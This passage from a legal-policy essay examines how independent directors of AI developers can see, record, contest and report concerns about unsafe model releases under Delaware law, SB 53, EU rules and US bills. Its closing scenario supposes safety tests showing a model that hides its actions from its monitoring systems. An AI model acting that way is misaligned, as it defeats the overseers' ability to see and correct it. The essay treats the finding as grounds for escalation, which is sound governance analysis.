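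Requiring companies to disclose split board votes might reveal little. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that about 3.3 percent of board votes at the Israeli companies they studied were not unanimous. At that rate, a board that voted on ten releases a year would have a split vote about once every three years. Requests for delay or more testing are more common, and a rule that covered only votes would miss most of what a good safety committee does.

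Publication could also make boards less candid. Executives might bring fewer doubts to directors whose disagreements will become news, and directors might drop an objection to spare the company embarrassment. Khanna and Ma suspected that China's rule had this second effect, but they did not measure it. The loss of candor is therefore uncertain, and the details of the rule could reduce it. When the US Federal Reserve announces an interest-rate decision, it names the members who voted against it, but it withholds the transcript of the debate for about five years. An AI company could publish the votes and a short reason for each dissent while keeping the test results and the discussion confidential.

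A confidential report to a regulator would put less strain on the board. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and it exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. The legislature could also require developers to include in them whether any director had objected to a release and why. The regulator could then question that director privately, as Israel's securities regulator questioned Bank Hapoalim after Amir Barnea resigned.

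A confidential report of a split vote would help only if the regulator could act on it in time, and SB 53 gives the regulator no power to stop a release. Some federal bills would create that power. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the secretary of commerce block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, according to Hashim and colleagues. A confidential report would be far more useful to an official with that power, and it would probably harm candour less than publishing the vote. Publication is still the better choice where the regulator is weak or close to the industry.

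### Legal costs and insurance

Directors have good protection if someone sues them for what they did on the board. Delaware lets a company pay a director's legal costs as they arise, provided the director promises to repay them if a court later finds the director was not entitled to the money. Many companies' bylaws require these payments. A company must reimburse a director who wins. If the charter or bylaws grant this cover, the board generally can't cancel it for past decisions, even if a dissenter has since been removed.

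A director's right to have the company cover legal costs mainly applies to defending a claim, so a director who sues for records or to stop a release usually has to pay. Directors' liability insurance is little help either, because it covers claims made against directors. Many policies also exclude claims that one insured director brings against another or that the company brings against its own directors, so a director who leaks board papers and is sued by the company may not be covered. Some policies make exceptions for whistleblowers, which is worth checking before joining the board.

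A company that wanted safety-minded directors to use their powers could promise in its bylaws to pay for a lawyer of their choice, up to a fixed amount, whenever they dispute a release. This would cost the company little and remove one reason for directors to stay quiet, especially for an academic who can't afford months of litigation against an AI company.

### Confidentiality and speaking to a regulator

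A director's duty of loyalty includes keeping the company's information confidential, even if the director has signed nothing. Giving test results to a journalist would ordinarily breach that duty, but the law gives more protection to disclosure to a regulator, particularly if the director suspects that the company is breaking the law. A federal statute protects anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Securities rules also forbid using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. Both protections cover directors as well as employees.

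A model can be dangerous without breaking any law, and a director who reports such a danger has much less protection than one who reports a legal violation. The director might argue that warning the authorities served the company's mission. That argument would be stronger at a public benefit corporation or a charity, but no court has settled whether it works for AI safety.

SB 53 reduces this problem because it requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If OpenAI or Anthropic promises a test in its framework and then skips it, the omission may be illegal even though no other law requires the test. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk may also be illegal, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. A worried director should therefore compare the release plan with the framework line by line. A warning that the release would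 break California law is harder for colleagues to dismiss than a worry about the model, because their duty of loyalty forbids them to knowingly cause the company to break the law.

The fine itself is unlikely to deter developers. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Because the law applies these penalties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, one violation can cost at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

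### Whether whistleblower laws reach directors

Whistleblower laws usually bar companies from using contracts to silence people and punish companies that retaliate. Most legislators have written them with employees in mind, but an independent director is by definition not an employee.

| Law | Whom it protects | Independent directors | Covers a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, the self-employed, shareholders, board members and others | Named | No |
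| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Left out | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial and comes from a catastrophic risk |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Not named | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

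The EU's whistleblower directive (European Union, 2019) protects members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body, "including non-executive members". Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a director who reported that a company had skipped this work should be protected. A director who thought the model was unsafe even though the company had met every requirement probably would not be.

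The directive also depends on national laws to take effect. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, found the directive's impact uneven across member states. An American director whom shareholders vote out in Delaware would find it very hard to enforce, even if the model was on sale in Europe.

SB 53 defines a "covered employee" so narrowly that it excludes most of a developer's staff as well as its independent directors. Earlier versions included contractors, but legislators removed them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of law. Directors, like any member of the public, can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency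 Services under SB 53. But most of the incidents it defines have already caused harm, so this channel rarely suits a warning about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill, has the broadest definition of danger. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, and no contract could waive that protection. The people it protects "include" employees and independent contractors, so a director who receives fees could try to argue that the list is not complete. That argument is difficult because the rest of the bill forbids retaliation in the terms of someone's employment or contract work. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, would extend the bill to anyone with access to a system under a written agreement. That might include a director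 who had signed one, but naming directors in the bill would be simpler.

More recent federal proposals don't clearly fill the gap. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 included protections for employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticised July's FRONTIER Act for leaving them out. In its November announcement of the SAFE AI Act, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised incident reporting and more transparency but did not mention whistleblowers.

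Adding directors to these laws would not give them the same protection employees get. The federal bill's main remedies are reinstatement and double back pay. A court that reinstated a director would be overruling the shareholders or trustees who are entitled to choose the board, and double a director's fee is a small penalty for a large company. Retaliation would also be hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection. Shareholders who remove a director without cause don't have to give any reason. Directors would gain more from the rules against silencing people, which would let them talk to a regulator without first working out whether the danger is also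 a crime.

### Who can take the company to court

A Delaware director can sue to obtain records or to settle who is lawfully on the board. But in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's supreme court held that a director who owned no stock could not sue on the company's behalf over a bad decision. This creates an awkward choice for AI companies, because a director with no shares has no financial reason to favour a fast release but also has no standing to challenge one in court.

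At a public benefit corporation, only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent. For a company worth $500 billion, listing reduces the required holding from $10 billion to $2 million. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore made this kind of lawsuit available to many more investors, though they would still have to overcome the courts' reluctance to second-guess a board.

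California treats charities differently. Its Corporations Code lets a director of a California public benefit nonprofit sue over a breach of the charitable trust, meaning the duty to use the charity's assets for its stated purpose. The director must notify the attorney general, who can join the case. Debra Turner sued her fellow directors at the Conrad Prebys Foundation, then lost her seat when the board did not re-elect her. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California's supreme court ruled that she could continue the case. Otherwise, a board could have ended any such lawsuit by getting rid of the director who brought it.

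The OpenAI Foundation operates in California but is a Delaware nonprofit, so its directors can't assume that this rule protects them. They may instead be able to sue as members, because OpenAI's 2016 bylaws make the directors the nonprofit's only members, and members of a Delaware nonprofit can sue on its behalf much as stockholders can sue on behalf of a corporation. But if the other directors voted a dissenter out, that person would stop being a member and might be unable to continue the suit. A complaint to the attorney general of either state would cost less and would not depend on staying on the board.

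### A week before release

Suppose a director learns from a summary of safety tests that a new model sometimes hides its actions from the systems monitoring it. The company plans to release the model in a week. The director thinks the release is unsafe, but most of the board has not read the summary.

| | Private company | Listed company | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **See** | Test reports, release plans and the company's legal advice, subject to the *Kalisman* exceptions | The same | The charity's own records; a controlled company's records may require a contract |
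| **Record** | A written objection in the board papers, and a dissent in the minutes if the board votes | The same | The same |
| **Demand** | Answers and a board vote, and a court order if the company withholds records | The same | The same; at a California charity, also a court order over misuse of its assets |
| **Disclose** | Suspected violations, to a regulator or law enforcement | The same, with extra care because the information could move the share price | The same, and misuse of charitable assets to the attorney general |

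On Monday, the director should ask in writing for the full test results, the safety framework, any outside evaluation and any legal advice about the release. If the model hid its actions outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, this may be a critical safety incident under SB 53. The company would have to report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the model hid its actions only in such a test, the reporting duty does not apply, but the framework may still require further safeguards before release.

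By Wednesday, the director can send the other directors a short memo identifying the result, the part of the framework it seems to violate and the additional test that would settle the question. The memo should ask for a board meeting before the release. The bylaws determine who can call a meeting and how much notice it needs, and at some companies a single director can't call one. A director without that power can still ask the chair to call a meeting and can phone colleagues individually, which is also the best way to find out who shares the concern.

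None of this gives one director the power to stop the release. If the board refuses to meet, or votes for the release on Friday, a director who suspects a violation can take the evidence to California's attorney general, preferably with a lawyer and without sending copies to anyone else. At a listed company, the director must not warn investors privately or sell shares first. If the company, listed or not, has misled investors about the model's safety, the director can also go to the SEC. Resigning on Friday might not warn the public in time, because even a listed company has four business days to report a resignation.

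At a charity that controls an AI company, the outcome depends on what the charity negotiated beforehand. A member of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can get the release halted if a majority of the committee agrees. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also receives the company board's papers. A director of a charity without such an agreement might spend the week establishing whether the charity is entitled to see the test results.
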